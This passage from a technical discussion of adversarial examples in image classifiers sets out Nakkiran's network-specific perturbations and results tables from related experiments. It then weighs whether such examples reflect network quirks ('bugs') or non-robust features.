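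The data in the two toy settings contains no fragile class of feature. All the features start out alike, and a feature becomes easy to disturb because its direction in the network overlaps with those of other features. Overlap can take any value, so this account gives no reason to expect two groups. Two groups are still possible, since real features surely differ in strength and a network might give the weak ones the directions that overlap most with others.

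### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

Some vulnerability fits neither class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed perturbations that fool one network but not others of the same architecture. The attack lowers the network's loss for the wrong target class, as usual, but also the average loss of ten other ResNet-18s for the *true* class. Anything in the perturbation that makes networks in general predict the target class raises this second loss, so the attack avoids it.

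Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, which labels each perturbed picture with the next class in the list. The columns on the right give the accuracy of the network trained on those pictures:

| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
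| ℓ∞ 8/255, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2 2.5, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2 2.5, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned something about the true classes from ordinary perturbations but almost nothing from Nakkiran's. With Nakkiran's, it learned to associate the visible content with the shifted labels instead. Crawford and colleagues repeated the test and got 7.8% on the true labels, below the 10% expected from guessing. A non-robust feature has to predict the label on ordinary images, and whatever these perturbations exploit does not seem to do that.

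Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values near −1 and +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fit nearly every label, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost all test images under a perturbation of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do.

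To find out how common such bugs are in ordinary attacks, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. They measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average output, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as large a change as between real images of the two classes. Among successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% scored below 0.1 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, compared with 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Small perturbations mostly exploit quirks of one network, whereas larger ones mostly change something its copies also respond to.

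They found that sharpness-aware minimisation (training against changes to the weights) affects one and not the other. It cut the share at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the perturbation needed to change shared features stayed at an average ℓ2 length of 0.38. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61. A defender of two kinds of feature would want evidence of this type, but this result separates bugs from features, not robust features from non-robust ones. Even the boundary between bugs and features may be soft, since Crawford and colleagues think the two sorts of adversarial example probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

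Bugs also complicate the histogram that could settle whether robustness is graded or all-or-nothing. An attack on a single neuron might succeed at a tiny radius because of a quirk of that network, and the neuron would then appear fragile even if the pattern it detects is robust. Testing each perturbation on retrained copies of the network would help to distinguish such quirks from patterns that are fragile themselves.
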